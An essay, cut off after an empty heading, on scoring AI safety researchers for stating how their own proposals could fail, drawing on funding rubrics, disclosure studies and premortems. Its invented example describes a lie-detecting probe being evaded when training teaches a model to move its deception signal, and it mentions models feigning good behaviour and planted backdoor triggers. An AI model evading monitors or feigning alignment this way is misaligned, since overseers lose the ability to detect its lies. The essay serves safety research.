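# Rewarding researchers for articulating how their own safety proposals could fail

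## What it means to score researchers on how their own proposals could fail

AI safety researchers try to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Much of their work consists of safety proposals, which are plans or methods meant to make these systems safer, whether or not anyone has tried them. A proposal might describe a new way to train a model or a way to monitor it once people are using it.

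Some fellowships, funders and prize competitions ask researchers to describe how their own safety proposals could fail, and some of them grade the answer. Grading makes the practice hard to design because researchers who might otherwise describe a weakness plainly have a reason to write whatever earns points or money, which may be a useful account of the weakness or may only sound like one. Few researchers have studied such schemes in AI safety, so most of the relevant evidence comes from machine learning conferences, psychology, medicine and studies of planning, where people face different pressures and often find out sooner whether they were wrong.

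### An example: a probe for lying

In an invented example, a researcher wants to detect when a language model is lying. As the model processes text, each layer of its network computes a long list of numbers called activations. The researcher gets the model to answer some questions honestly and others falsely, records the activations at one layer each time, and fits a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets apart. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the activations *a*, written *w·a + b*, where the weights *w* and the constant *b* are fitted to the recorded examples. It flags an answer as a lie when the sum passes a threshold. The researcher proposes that developers run the probe alongside the model and later penalise the model in training whenever the probe flags an answer.

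Now the researcher has to write something about how this could fail. One version runs:

> Our probe may not generalise to other models or settings.

Another runs:

> If developers penalise the model whenever the probe flags an answer, training could move the signal to a part of the activations that the probe does not read, and the model would keep lying. We would see fewer flags but no fall in false answers to questions the model can answer correctly. I put the chance of this at 40 per cent in our planned training run.

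The longer version rests on how the penalty works, which is by pushing *w·a* down on flagged answers. A model can lower *w·a* by ceasing to lie, or by changing its activations so that its lies no longer line up with *w*. Either change satisfies the penalty, which does not itself require the model to be honest. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) raise the same worry outside this invented case, about representation engineering, a family of methods that find concepts such as honesty in a model's activations and adjust them. They warn that combining such methods with training may teach a system to deceive more effectively.

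The longer statement describes a failure mode, which is a specific way a proposal could fail and the conditions under which it would. Dung and Mai use the term a little more broadly, for any condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Their definition suits their purpose of comparing techniques, but someone grading a proposal also needs to know how it would fail, because that is the part a reader can look for.

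A limitation is any restriction on what a piece of research shows, and it may be trivial or fatal. Suppose the researcher had obtained every false answer by instructing the model to lie. The probe might then detect obedience to that instruction and miss lies the model tells unprompted, which could be fatal to the proposal. "May not generalise" is also a limitation, but readers learn nothing from it because it is true of nearly every classifier.

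Performative hedging means admitting vague, minor or unavoidable weaknesses in order to look candid, without telling the reader anything that bears on the main claim. Graders cannot see the motive, and an honest author who has not thought any further may write the same sentence, so graders can only score what is on the page.

An outside critic is anyone other than the authors who looks for failure modes, whether or not they were assigned to. A red team is a group assigned to find weaknesses in someone else's plan or system. A red team might train a model to beat the probe, for example.

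### Unfinished, ineffective or harmful

A researcher who proposes a probe to detect a model's lies could interpret a request for "risks" in three ways. The project may not be finished, because the researcher could run out of computing time or fail to collect enough clear examples of lying. The method may not work, and the probe could miss lies even if the researcher completes every step. The work may also do harm, for instance if a developer uses the published probe to train a model whose lies are harder to find.

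The questions overlap in places. If the signal moves to where the probe can't detect it, the method has failed, and that failure becomes a harm once someone trusts the probe's negative result and releases the model. But an answer to one question is a poor substitute for an answer to another. "We may run out of computing time" is honest and specific, but it has no bearing on whether a probe can detect lies. It is also by far the least embarrassing thing to admit, so researchers who are asked only about "risks" will probably give many answers like it.

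### What existing schemes ask for

MATS's *Research Plan* (2024) is an assignment for new AI safety researchers on a fellowship that pairs them with experienced mentors. The Summer 2024 cohort had to write roughly two to five pages, which the organisers expected to take five to eight hours. The plan had to include a theory of change, an explanation of how the project would reduce some risk from AI. MATS asked scholars to include "the main failure modes you might encounter" in that explanation.

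Graders score the assignment on a 100-point rubric, which allots 20 points to the threat the project addresses, 40 to the theory of change and 40 to planned activities and outputs. Under "risk analysis", within the theory of change, graders check whether the plan indicates any failure modes and has a way to mitigate them. Failure modes have no separate points, and the same 40 points also cover the soundness of the proposed mechanism, the clarity of the reasoning and the handling of dangerous information. If a grader divided the 40 points evenly among the three headings in that part, and then between the two questions under risk analysis, failure modes would be worth just under seven points. MATS does not specify a split, so a grader could also give a high mark to a plan without any failure modes.

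The rubric has separate questions about harm (dual-use research and hazardous information) and delay (how the timeline would change if the planned activities did not succeed), so the failure-mode question should be about the method. But it is worded as "failure modes of the proposed research activities", and a scholar could fairly answer that with a list of experiments that might not run. The rubric links the phrase to an encyclopaedia entry on failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering procedure that is much more demanding than the rubric's one-line question. In this procedure, a team goes through a system part by part and writes down how each part could fail and what would follow.

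MATS also gave the assignment two purposes. It wanted scholars to evaluate their projects critically and to learn to explain the importance of their work "persuasively and tactfully", so it modelled the plan on an ideal application to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker. It told scholars to assume that their mentors, whose assessment mattered most for staying in the programme, would read the result. A scholar with a serious doubt about the project therefore had to disclose it in a document that was also a draft funding pitch. Reviewers kept scoring research plans in later cohorts, and *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, an analysis of MATS data, examines whether those scores track mentors' evaluations.

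Another template, from AI Safety Camp, has a section on "risks and downsides" that covers only potential harm. The camp is an online programme in which teams form around projects and work on them for about three months. The template is undated but includes projects from the camp's ninth edition as examples. Applicants consider whether their project could turn out "net negative for the world", for example by speeding up AI capabilities. The organisers expressly exclude steps that prove harder than expected, and they tell applicants that a project has no downside risk if its worst realistic outcome is achieving nothing.

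On that reading, a probe that fails has no downside if nobody uses it, but it does if a developer relies on it. An applicant who treats "it might not work" as a planning matter could miss this difference. The planning part of the template prompts applicants to consider what can go wrong and what the backup plan is. It also suggests stating the assumptions about AI and society on which the theory of change depends, which comes closer to addressing the method. These are suggestions for people unsure what to write. AI Safety Camp's call for its January to April 2026 edition lists four selection criteria, the same as for 2025: theory of change, project plan, downside risk and the project lead. On downside risk, the organisers reject any project they expect to advance capabilities more than safety, but no criterion concerns how the method could fail.

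Larger funders can leave the same gap. The Alignment Project's *Application Guidance* covers a £15 million fund that the UK AI Security Institute and a coalition of partners opened in July 2025, with typical grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Assessors judge first-stage applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team. "Potential risks and mitigation strategies" are listed under feasibility, with timeline and budget, so applicants would naturally write about what could stop them from finishing the project. Shortlisted applicants spend about four weeks refining their proposal with an assigned research sponsor, who may well question them about the method. The guidance does not list the second-stage criteria, and each funder in the coalition may apply its own.

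A 2026 prize competition run by the Future of Life Foundation (FLF) comes closest to grading the quality of an admission. *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs* invited entrants to build AI-assisted methods for investigating difficult questions, such as the origins of COVID-19. Entries closed on 19 July, and FLF announced more than $200,000 in awards on 1 October. The competition's *Judging Criteria* include the line "Failure modes and uncertainties are named and bounded, not hidden". Bounding a weakness means saying how far it extends, which "may not generalise" does not do. But the line is one of three under one of seven headings, and an entry could win the top prize by doing well under only a few of them. The entries were also tools for inquiry, and none had to be a safety proposal.

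Organisers ask for self-criticism, and some score it. But none of these four sets a fixed number of points in its published criteria for explaining how the method itself could fail.

### Why the question weighs more in safety research

In most applied research, other people correct an over-optimistic author fairly quickly. If a program for sorting photographs does badly on new photographs, its users notice. But a safety method may have to work on systems more capable than any that exist, or in situations that nobody can stage in advance. Dung and Mai point out that researchers do not understand well why models generalise as they do beyond their training examples, including when they are trained for good behaviour. A model might behave well throughout training and differently afterwards. They accept that it is inherently uncertain whether a technique would fail in new circumstances.

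When no test can show whether a safety proposal works, researchers have to rely more on careful reasoning about the conditions under which it would fail. The proposal's author is well placed to provide that reasoning because they chose the assumptions, but they also have the most to lose by providing it.

Methods can also fail together. Many developers now rely on defence in depth, which means stacking several protections so that one still holds when another gives way. Dung and Mai work through the arithmetic. A single technique with a 0.01 chance of failing leaves a 0.01 chance of disaster. Ten weaker techniques, each with a 0.1 chance of failing, do far better if their failures are independent, because all ten must fail at once:

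0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

If instead the layers always fail together, the chance stays at 0.1, making the ten layers ten times as likely to fail as the single good technique. Real protections lie between these extremes, depending on how many failure modes they share.

To get a first idea, Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven general failure modes. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they rate highly; another replaces the human raters with an AI, and in the third a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. By their analysis all three can fail under the same five conditions:

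- AI capabilities jump suddenly or far beyond the human level.
- Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour.
- Narrow training on bad examples spreads into bad behaviour generally.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations.

They also cite an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model, and three standard techniques used together did not remove it.

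Dung and Mai's exercise was theoretical, and they call it highly exploratory. The entries in their grid are judgements based on argument, and they do not always agree with the accompanying text. In the text, Dung and Mai accept that one technique, iterated amplification, may be prone to deception and collusion, but in the grid they mark it as prone to neither. Their argument for looking at shared failures does not depend on any single entry, though, and it has implications for what an author should write. By their count, six of the seven techniques are exposed to dangerous generalisation. An author who admits only that a method "may not generalise" is therefore describing a weakness of almost every alternative, which does not help anyone decide which protections to combine. The probe's author, by contrast, names a condition (training against the probe) that a developer can check against the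 other layers. Dung and Mai recommend that future research on the failure modes of safety proposals consider how far other proposals share them.

### Two hypotheses about scoring

The argument for scoring, called the improvement hypothesis, is that it makes the research better. Researchers know which assumptions their proposals rely on, but many stop looking for problems once a proposal seems to work. Points for identifying a good failure mode give them a reason to keep looking, and if they find one before the experiment begins, they can still change the experiment.

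If that is right, the effect should show up outside the paragraph about failure. The probe's author would add a run that trains the model against the probe, or would stop advising developers to use it in training. Outside critics would find fewer serious failure modes that the author had missed. Across many authors, failures they gave a 40 per cent chance would happen about 40 per cent of the time.

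The hedging hypothesis holds that scoring teaches researchers to hedge, because graders usually know less about a proposal than its author and cannot easily tell when the worst weakness is missing from the list. An author who admits that weakness may lose the grant, but can get credit for candour by admitting something harmless instead. After a round or two, authors learn which admissions are safe and pass them on to the next cohort. Admissions would then become longer and more alike across proposals, and focus on weaknesses that every project has. The experiments would not change, and critics would find as many unlisted failures as before. Some authors would also learn to list specific failure modes that are very unlikely or already fixed, and a grader who looked only for vagueness would not catch this.

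Both hypotheses predict that authors will list more weaknesses once they are rewarded for it, and that scores will rise as people get used to the rubric, so neither result shows which hypothesis is right. Both could also be true. The same scheme could lead careful authors to run better experiments and everyone else to reuse safe sentences, and an average over the whole cohort would hide both effects.

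## What researchers gain and lose by admitting weaknesses

Whether scoring improves research or only teaches hedging depends partly on what researchers expect to happen to them if they admit a weakness. Most of the evidence comes from papers on completed research in machine learning and psychology. Researchers who submit safety proposals have often not started the work and may be asking for money, so these results may only partly apply to them.

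### What machine learning researchers feared

Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022), in *REAL ML*, developed worksheets for describing the limitations of a machine learning paper and tested them with 30 researchers in three stages. Twenty machine learning researchers were each interviewed while going through a paper they had already made public as if it had not yet come out. Six people who knew the field but worked in areas such as psychology and research ethics then commented on the worksheets and on habits that machine learning researchers might take for granted. Finally, four more machine learning researchers used a near-final version on papers they were still writing and answered a survey.

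More than half of the participants said they feared that disclosing limitations would get a paper rejected. One disclosed only a few of the limitations they knew about, to avoid giving reviewers "fuel" to "trash their paper". The same participant believed that reviewers also reject papers for listing too few, which would push authors to list enough limitations to look conscientious but not enough to hurt the paper's chances. Another participant listed only three or four per paper, and a third left out possible harms to society because other machine learning papers did not mention them. Advisers had told two participants that they listed too many limitations.

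Some authors also had trouble seeing the weaknesses in their work. Before using the worksheets, many participants defined a limitation simply as a lack of generalisability or robustness, which more or less amounts to writing "may not generalise". Junior researchers reported more difficulty, but two experienced researchers who reported none gave equally narrow definitions. A reward will not help such authors without some guidance.

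The worksheets offer such guidance. Users first consider where their limitations come from, such as unavoidable constraints, experiments that went wrong and choices they made. They see a list of common types only after that, because participants who saw the list first stuck too closely to its examples. For each limitation, they write down what they could have done instead and what different readers need to know. The exercise takes at least 1 hour 45 minutes. All four survey participants felt better prepared to write about their limitations afterwards, but nobody compared their text with what they would have written without the worksheets. Several interviewees said they would have changed their research if they had thought about its limitations earlier. This fits the improvement hypothesis, but it is only their guess in hindsight.

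Smith and colleagues recruited largely through social media and their own networks, and they suspect that their participants were more open about limitations than most. At the time of the interviews, they knew of no major machine learning venue that required a limitations section. ACL and EMNLP, two large conferences on language processing, now require one, and *What Limits Us?* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of their accepted papers from 2022 to 2025 lacked it. Some conferences also tell reviewers not to punish honesty about limitations, and NeurIPS tells them to reward it in its review form, which *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) reproduces.

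### Whether reviewers punish candour

The interviews show what authors expected reviewers to do, which may differ from what reviewers actually do. A software engineering researcher expressed the same worry in a 2017 survey, *A Community's Perspective on the Status and Future of Peer Review*, fearing that reviewers "will simply pick on" any limitation an author was too honest about. But nobody seems to have tested this by showing human reviewers the same paper with and without its stated limitations.

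In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) tested how language models judge papers that admit weaknesses. Guo made two copies of each of 21 public papers, deleting the stated limitations and negative results from one and the same amount of background text from the other. Two OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then estimated where each copy ranked among all submissions. The copies without limitations ranked lower on average, by 1.1 percentile points with the OpenAI models and 1.4 with Claude. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, and Claude would have accepted the same four papers either way. If stating limitations does lower a paper's rank with these models, Guo estimates the average drop at no more than 0.1 points for the OpenAI models and 0.8 for Claude.

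This is good news for candid authors, but the deleted passages contained only weaknesses that authors had been willing to publish. The fear expressed in the interviews was about the weaknesses they left out. To learn how admitting those would affect authors, someone would have to add them to the papers.

Hedging throughout a proposal may hurt its reviews more than stating a specific limitation. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had a language model rewrite 504 conference submissions in confident and hesitant styles without changing the scientific content. The hesitant versions had about 14 hedging expressions per thousand words, and the confident ones had fewer than one. AI reviewers systematically favoured the confident versions. An author facing such a reviewer would do better to describe one failure mode bluntly than to soften every claim, and human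 readers would find that more useful too.

### How people judge scientists who admit error

Psychologists have studied the related question of how admitting an error affects a scientist's reputation. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had failed to reproduce a finding. Some imagined the finding was their own and predicted what other scientists would think of them. Others imagined it was someone else's and gave their opinion of that person. On a five-point scale where higher scores meant a worse reputation, the predictions averaged 2.87 and the opinions 2.24.

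In some versions of the story, the scientist publicly conceded that they seemed to have been wrong, and in others they insisted that the effect was real. Participants judging someone else gave the scientist who conceded an average of 2.09 and the one who did not 2.38. Participants who imagined themselves in the story expected conceding to make almost no difference.

The gap between 2.87 and 2.24 may exaggerate how much scientists overestimate the damage, since people may also think themselves more forgiving than they are. Most participants were psychologists, and many came from Twitter, where interest in replication was high. The failure in the story was also already public, which is a larger problem for a grading scheme. The scientist could only concede or resist, whereas a researcher making a safety proposal can often keep quiet about a problem that nobody else has noticed.

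Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, included a case closer to that one. They described a researcher who had published an interesting result, and 4,786 American adults rated the researcher's ability and ethics before and after learning what happened next. When the researcher failed to reproduce the result and published the failure, ability ratings rose by 0.26 standard deviations and ethics ratings by 0.44. When the researcher dismissed the failure instead, both fell by about 0.3. A smaller group of 313 psychology researchers gave broadly similar answers.

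The same survey gives applicants a reason to discount this. Participants compared a scientist whose results were boring but certain with one whose results were exciting but uncertain. The psychology researchers considered the boring scientist better and more ethical by a wide margin, but they expected the exciting one to be more likely to get and keep a job. Fellowship applicants may reasonably care more about getting a job than about their reputation.

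People outside science also respond well to self-criticism, or at least badly to its opposite. In two experiments with 702 German-speaking participants, Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, used invented interviews with psychologists. In one of them the psychologist expressed doubts about an old finding, called it definite, or described it without saying either. Participants then rated the credibility of his future research on a six-point scale:

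| What the psychologist did | Average credibility |
|---|---|
| Expressed doubts | 4.28 |
| Said nothing about doubts | 4.24 |
| Denied having doubts | 3.63 |

Denying any doubt was harmful, while expressing doubt brought no more benefit than saying nothing about it. A form that asks directly for failure modes might therefore change the incentive a little, because an author who answers "none" is denying doubt rather than staying silent.

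Two details of these experiments are less encouraging. The psychologist said there "might be reasons" why the result no longer held, but he did not name any. In the earlier experiment, participants trusted a psychologist more if he promised to reform his research methods, but promising many reforms earned no more trust than promising some. Participants seem to have responded more to the attitude than to the substance. Trained graders may be less easily swayed, but performative hedging relies on this response.

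### Doubts that stay private

Many researchers have weaknesses in their work that they could admit. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which invited psychologists to publish a statement about a finding of their own that they no longer believed. The problem had to affect the main result, and the researcher had to take responsibility for it. The project's website had about 4,700 page views, but it received only 13 statements, seven of them after the organisers had circulated a draft of their paper.

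In one statement, Christopher Chabris wrote that he and his co-author on a 1992 study of 16 chess masters had tried several rules for discarding outlying trials and had chosen an uncommon one that favoured their hypothesis. A reader of the original paper could hardly have discovered this.

The project also ran an anonymous survey, which 316 scientists completed. Of these, 44 per cent had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, and another 14 per cent were unsure whether they had. When they described the case they felt most responsible for, only 17 per cent said their loss of confidence was on the public record. The respondents were not a representative sample, so these figures are weak evidence of how common such doubts are among scientists generally.

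Among those who had kept quiet, the most common reason, given by 68 per cent, was that they did not feel sure enough. Almost half thought the finding had attracted too little attention to need a correction, a third worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings, and a quarter did not know of a suitable place to publish one. Only 24 per cent worried about how others would see it. People may understate that motive even in an anonymous survey, but if the answers are roughly right, a scheme could draw out many doubts without offering a reward. A required section gives authors a place to report doubts, and asking for a probability lets them do so before they are sure. The researcher who proposed the lie-detecting probe, for example, could report a 40 per cent chance that training would defeat it without having to believe that it would.

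### Building and breaking

Some people in AI safety argue that the field gives more status to those who propose ideas than to those who find flaws in them. Solving a central problem would make a researcher famous, but finding the flaw in a colleague's proposal annoys the colleague and earns little credit for skill, since most people assume the proposal had a flaw somewhere. Critics therefore have little reason to describe in detail how a proposal would fail rather than just say "that won't work."

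Computer security rewards people who find flaws. Companies pay them bounties, and public rankings and conferences make them well known. A few AI safety researchers have also made their names largely by finding flaws in other people's proposals. So where critics get less credit than the people who make proposals, organisers can change that.

No one seems to have measured what AI safety researchers gain or lose by admitting weaknesses. The nearest evidence is about AI reviewers. *LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of revision and AI review, and most of the human-written papers that still scored relatively low after six rounds were studies of limitations or risks. Human experts had given those papers scores comparable to those of papers proposing methods. If a funder used such a model to screen applications, it might add to the bias against researchers who look for flaws.

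An author who criticises their own proposal earns the small credit given for finding flaws, but risks the larger credit they hoped to earn for the proposal itself.

### Admitting a weakness to win people over

Disclosure can also help the author. In 1993 the psychologists Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle tested a courtroom tactic called stealing thunder, in which a lawyer reveals a damaging fact about their own side before the opponent can. Mock jurors gave the fact less weight when the side it damaged revealed it first, apparently because they found that side more credible.

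The tactic gives an author a good reason to mention a weakness that reviewers are likely to find anyway. Readers also benefit if the weakness is real. The jurors could see for themselves that the fact was damaging, but a grader reading a technical proposal often can't tell whether an admitted weakness is serious. *Are We There Yet?* (2024) warns that authors can fill a limitations section with trivial weaknesses, or with ones they already know how to answer, and that AI reviewers tend to repeat these as the paper's main problems.

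### Why silence does not give authors away

An argument from economics seems to make rewards unnecessary. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out a version of it in 1981, for sellers who know the quality of their goods. Applied to research, the argument assumes that each proposal has a soundness score, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. It also assumes that each author knows their proposal's score and can prove it to readers without effort or expense.

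Suppose readers assume that a silent author's proposal is average, with a score of 0.5. Every author with a higher score will then disclose it. Only authors with scores below 0.5 stay silent, so readers lower their estimate to 0.25, and every author above 0.25 discloses. This continues until only authors with the lowest scores have any reason to stay silent. Readers can then assume that a silent author has the lowest possible score, so hiding a weakness gains nothing.

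But readers have to know that a silent author is hiding something. Suppose that half of all authors have never examined their proposals for failure modes and so have nothing to disclose. Their scores average 0.5, and readers cannot tell them apart from authors who looked and did not like what they found. Authors who know their score will now keep quiet if it is below some cut-off *t*, and *t* must equal the average score of everyone who is silent:

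*t* = (½ × ½ + ½ × *t* × *t*/2) / (½ + ½ × *t*)

This simplifies to *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, which gives *t* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. An author who knows that their proposal deserves 0.1 can stay silent, and readers will rate it at about 0.41. This works because many other authors are silent only because they have not looked for weaknesses.

Making the statement compulsory ends complete silence, but it does not restore the original argument, because an author cannot show that a disclosed weakness is the worst one they know about. A partial list therefore looks the same as a full one. Participants in the experiments by Altenmüller and colleagues also did not treat silence as bad news. They trusted the psychologist who said nothing roughly as much as the one who expressed doubts.

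### A simple model of the author's choice

A small model with invented numbers shows how these incentives combine. Suppose an author knows of a serious weakness and measures gains and losses in terms of the chance of winning a grant. An author who discloses the weakness loses *a*, because some reviewers will think less of the proposal, but gains a bonus *b* from the scheme. If the author says nothing, someone else finds the weakness with probability *q*, and the author then loses *c*.

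Disclosure is worth *b* − *a*, and silence is worth −*qc* on average. The author therefore discloses when

*b* + *qc* > *a*

Suppose a researcher loses 0.15 by disclosing a weakness. If the researcher hides it, a critic has a 0.2 chance of finding it, and the researcher then loses 0.5. Hiding the weakness therefore loses 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 on average, which is 0.05 less than disclosing it, so a bonus of more than 0.05 would make disclosure the better choice for the researcher.

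The trouble starts when the author can also admit something trivial. Hardly anyone thinks less of a proposal because it "may not generalise", so the cost of that admission is close to zero. Suppose that the scheme pays a flat bonus of 0.06 for any statement that contains an admission:

| What the author admits | Bonus | Cost of disclosure | Expected cost of being found out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
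| Nothing | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Only the trivial weakness | 0.06 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Only the serious weakness | 0.06 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Both | 0.06 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.09 |

The author does best by admitting the trivial weakness and hiding the serious one. A larger bonus would not help, because it raises the last three totals by the same amount. Paying for each admission separately would lead the author to admit the serious weakness once the bonus passed 0.05, but it would also pay for every trivial admission the author could think of, and readers would have to find the serious one among them.

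Organisers can change the other quantities instead. If outside critics found hidden weaknesses more than 30 per cent of the time, researchers would benefit from disclosure without any bonus, because the expected loss from hiding a weakness would exceed 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, the loss from disclosing it. Organisers could also reduce the loss from disclosure, for example by withholding the statement from reviewers until they had scored the rest of the proposal. Researchers act on the loss they expect, which may be larger than the real one, as Fetterman and Sassenberg found for reputations. If the real loss were 0.08, researchers would already benefit from disclosure, but those who believed it was 0.15 would still keep quiet. A funder could then publish the results of applicants who had disclosed weaknesses, which would cost less than a bonus.

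If the scheme pays a bonus, the bonus for admitting a serious weakness must exceed the bonus for admitting a trivial one by more than 0.05 in this example. Either someone has to judge which weaknesses are serious, or the payment has to depend on whether the author's predictions turn out to be accurate.

The model also assumes that the author already knows about the serious weakness. Many will not, and looking for it takes time and may turn up something damaging to admit. Under a flat bonus, an author who already has a trivial weakness to admit has no reason to look further.

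## Finding failures with a premortem

Researchers who have not noticed any weaknesses in their proposals need a way to look for them before being asked to write about them. The best-known method is the premortem, an exercise from project management in which people assume that a plan has failed and write down why. There is little research on premortems, and none of the studies below involved AI safety.

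### Klein's procedure

The psychologist Gary Klein made the method popular with a short magazine article. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a session that a team holds at the start of a project, once everyone knows the plan:

1. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
2. For a few minutes everyone writes down, on their own, every reason they can think of, especially reasons they would normally be too polite or too cautious to mention.
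3. The project manager reads out one reason, then the next person reads out a different one, and they keep going round until they have recorded them all.
4. After the session, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

In an ordinary review, the leader asks what might go wrong. According to McKinsey Quarterly, people often hold back even when the leader wants honest criticism, because teams are most harmonious at the start of a project and raising problems can seem disloyal. In a premortem, the leader tells the team to assume the project has already failed, so their task is to explain why.

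The Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), an association of companies that run US Department of Energy sites, has turned the exercise into a half-day routine. Its *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017) recommends inviting a "wild card", an experienced person with no connection to the project. The silent writing can last 20 minutes, and the facilitator ends it when fewer than a fifth of the team are still writing. The whole team then works out how to handle each risk, and members can mark the three that worry them most. EFCOG advises holding the session early, because raising a risk later can sound like criticism of whoever made the decision. A training sheet called *Pre-Mortem* recommends reviewing the list every three or four months to see whether any of the problems are emerging.

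Klein gives an example from a project to bring new algorithms to military air-campaign planners. A team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting used the premortem to point out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The session worked because it got people to say what they already knew, and an author working alone would miss that benefit.

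### A premortem on the probe

Suppose the probe's author, the engineer who will run the training, and a colleague from an unrelated project hold a premortem. If the leader says only that the project failed, the easiest explanation is that the team ran out of computing time, so it makes sense to make Klein's opening more specific for a safety proposal. The leader might say that the team finished on time, that a developer used the probe and saw hardly any flags, and that users discovered a year after release that the model had been lying to them throughout.

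After ten minutes of silent writing, the list might look like this:

| Reason for the failure | How the team could have noticed | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty taught the model to move the signal instead of to stop lying | Flags fell, but false answers to questions the model could answer did not | Add a run that trains the model against the probe |
| Every lie in the examples was one the model had been told to tell | The probe missed lies the model told without instruction | Collect unprompted lies and test the probe on them first |
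| The model misled users with statements that were true | Users came away with false beliefs although every sentence checked out | Add misleading true statements to the examples, or promise only to detect false ones |
| There were so many false alarms that the developer raised the threshold | Most flagged answers turned out to be honest | Measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations |

The false-alarm problem is easy to miss because a probe can have it and still look accurate. Suppose the model gives 100,000 answers, 100 of them lies, and the probe catches 90 per cent of the lies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest answers. It then flags 90 lies and 999 honest answers, so only about one flag in twelve is a lie. A developer tired of checking false alarms might raise the threshold, but the probe would then miss more lies.

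The author can now write about several conditions under which the probe would fail, and three of the four changes are experiments or measurements that could go into the research plan. But this session was invented, and everyone in it was perceptive. We would need experiments to find out whether real premortems produce lists like this.

### More reasons, and better ones?

Klein's article cites one piece of research, a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington on prospective hindsight, or imagining that a future event has already happened. According to Klein, they found that it "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

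Their finding was narrower than that. Collins points out in *The premortem* that people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. Someone who would have listed ten reasons might therefore list thirteen, and the extra three could all be trivial. Other organisations have since stretched the figure further. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* says that people who imagine an event has already occurred have a "30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes", but the experiment did not test how well people predict the future.

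If a grading scheme requires authors to hold a premortem, their lists of possible failures may get longer without getting better, and a grader who counted items would mistake the added length for improvement.

A premortem does not always help people find more reasons a plan could fail. Two laboratory experiments compared it with imagining the worst case. The two methods produced similar numbers of reasons when 72 people each evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, but the premortem produced more when 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan. In both experiments, the two methods led people to different kinds of reasons.

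Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, offers better evidence on quality. As Collins describes the study, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in randomly assigned teams of four to six, and each team learned either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams had 45 minutes to identify the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. Senior faculty members rated the risks without knowing which method had produced them. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility.

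The plan came from a real case, so the panel could also check whether the teams had foreseen the serious problems that the original planners missed. The premortem teams did better at this too, and foreseeing real problems is closer to what a safety funder wants than a high score for plausibility. But 101 people in teams of that size make only about 17 to 25 teams, divided between two methods. Gallop also found the premortem superior in three of the hypothesis tests, which suggests that it was not better on every measure. Most safety proposals also have no historical case to check the answers against.

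The largest collection of real premortems comes from the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina. EFCOG reviewed 39 premortems held there over almost eight years, which identified 1,232 risks in total. The average session took about three hours and produced 32 risks. On projects that had moved on to a full risk register, 313 of the 425 registered risks came from the premortem and the other 112 from a later review that went through the project one activity at a time.

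EFCOG concluded that premortems find risks far more efficiently than other techniques. But the premortem always came first, so it got credit for risks that any method would have found. EFCOG had no comparison group of projects without premortems and did not report which risks occurred.

The risks that the premortems missed may be more informative. EFCOG reports that 19 per cent of the risks from the later reviews fell into the two most serious categories, the same share as for the premortems. The whole breakdown is identical for the two groups, so one set of figures may be a copying error. If the figures are right, the premortems found about 59 of the most serious risks and missed about 21. After the team has listed its first ideas in a premortem, a safety researcher could do a similar second pass by going through the proposal one assumption at a time.

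### Lower confidence is a weak test

Several researchers have measured whether a premortem makes people less sure of a plan. In Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, 178 university students evaluated a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. By Collins's account, imagining that the plan had failed lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or listing only cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

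Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott's *Premortem* found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students, who evaluated a university's plan to make people change their email passwords within five days of a possible security breach. One group did a premortem, imagining that the plan had failed completely. A second group imagined that it had succeeded completely, and a third did an unrelated task. Only the premortem group's confidence differed from the third group's.

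These results are fairly consistent, but lower confidence is only an improvement if people were too confident before. Nobody carried out the lockdown plan, so there is no way to tell whether the students' doubts were justified, or whether their confidence recovered because they had repaired the plan or just because they had written some solutions down. If an author gives a sound proposal a 90 per cent chance of working and a premortem lowers that to 60, the author's calibration has become worse.

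The purpose of a premortem is to find specific failure modes and do something about them. A funder that only wanted to make applicants less confident could use a quicker method than a half-day premortem. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence.

### Blaming the weather

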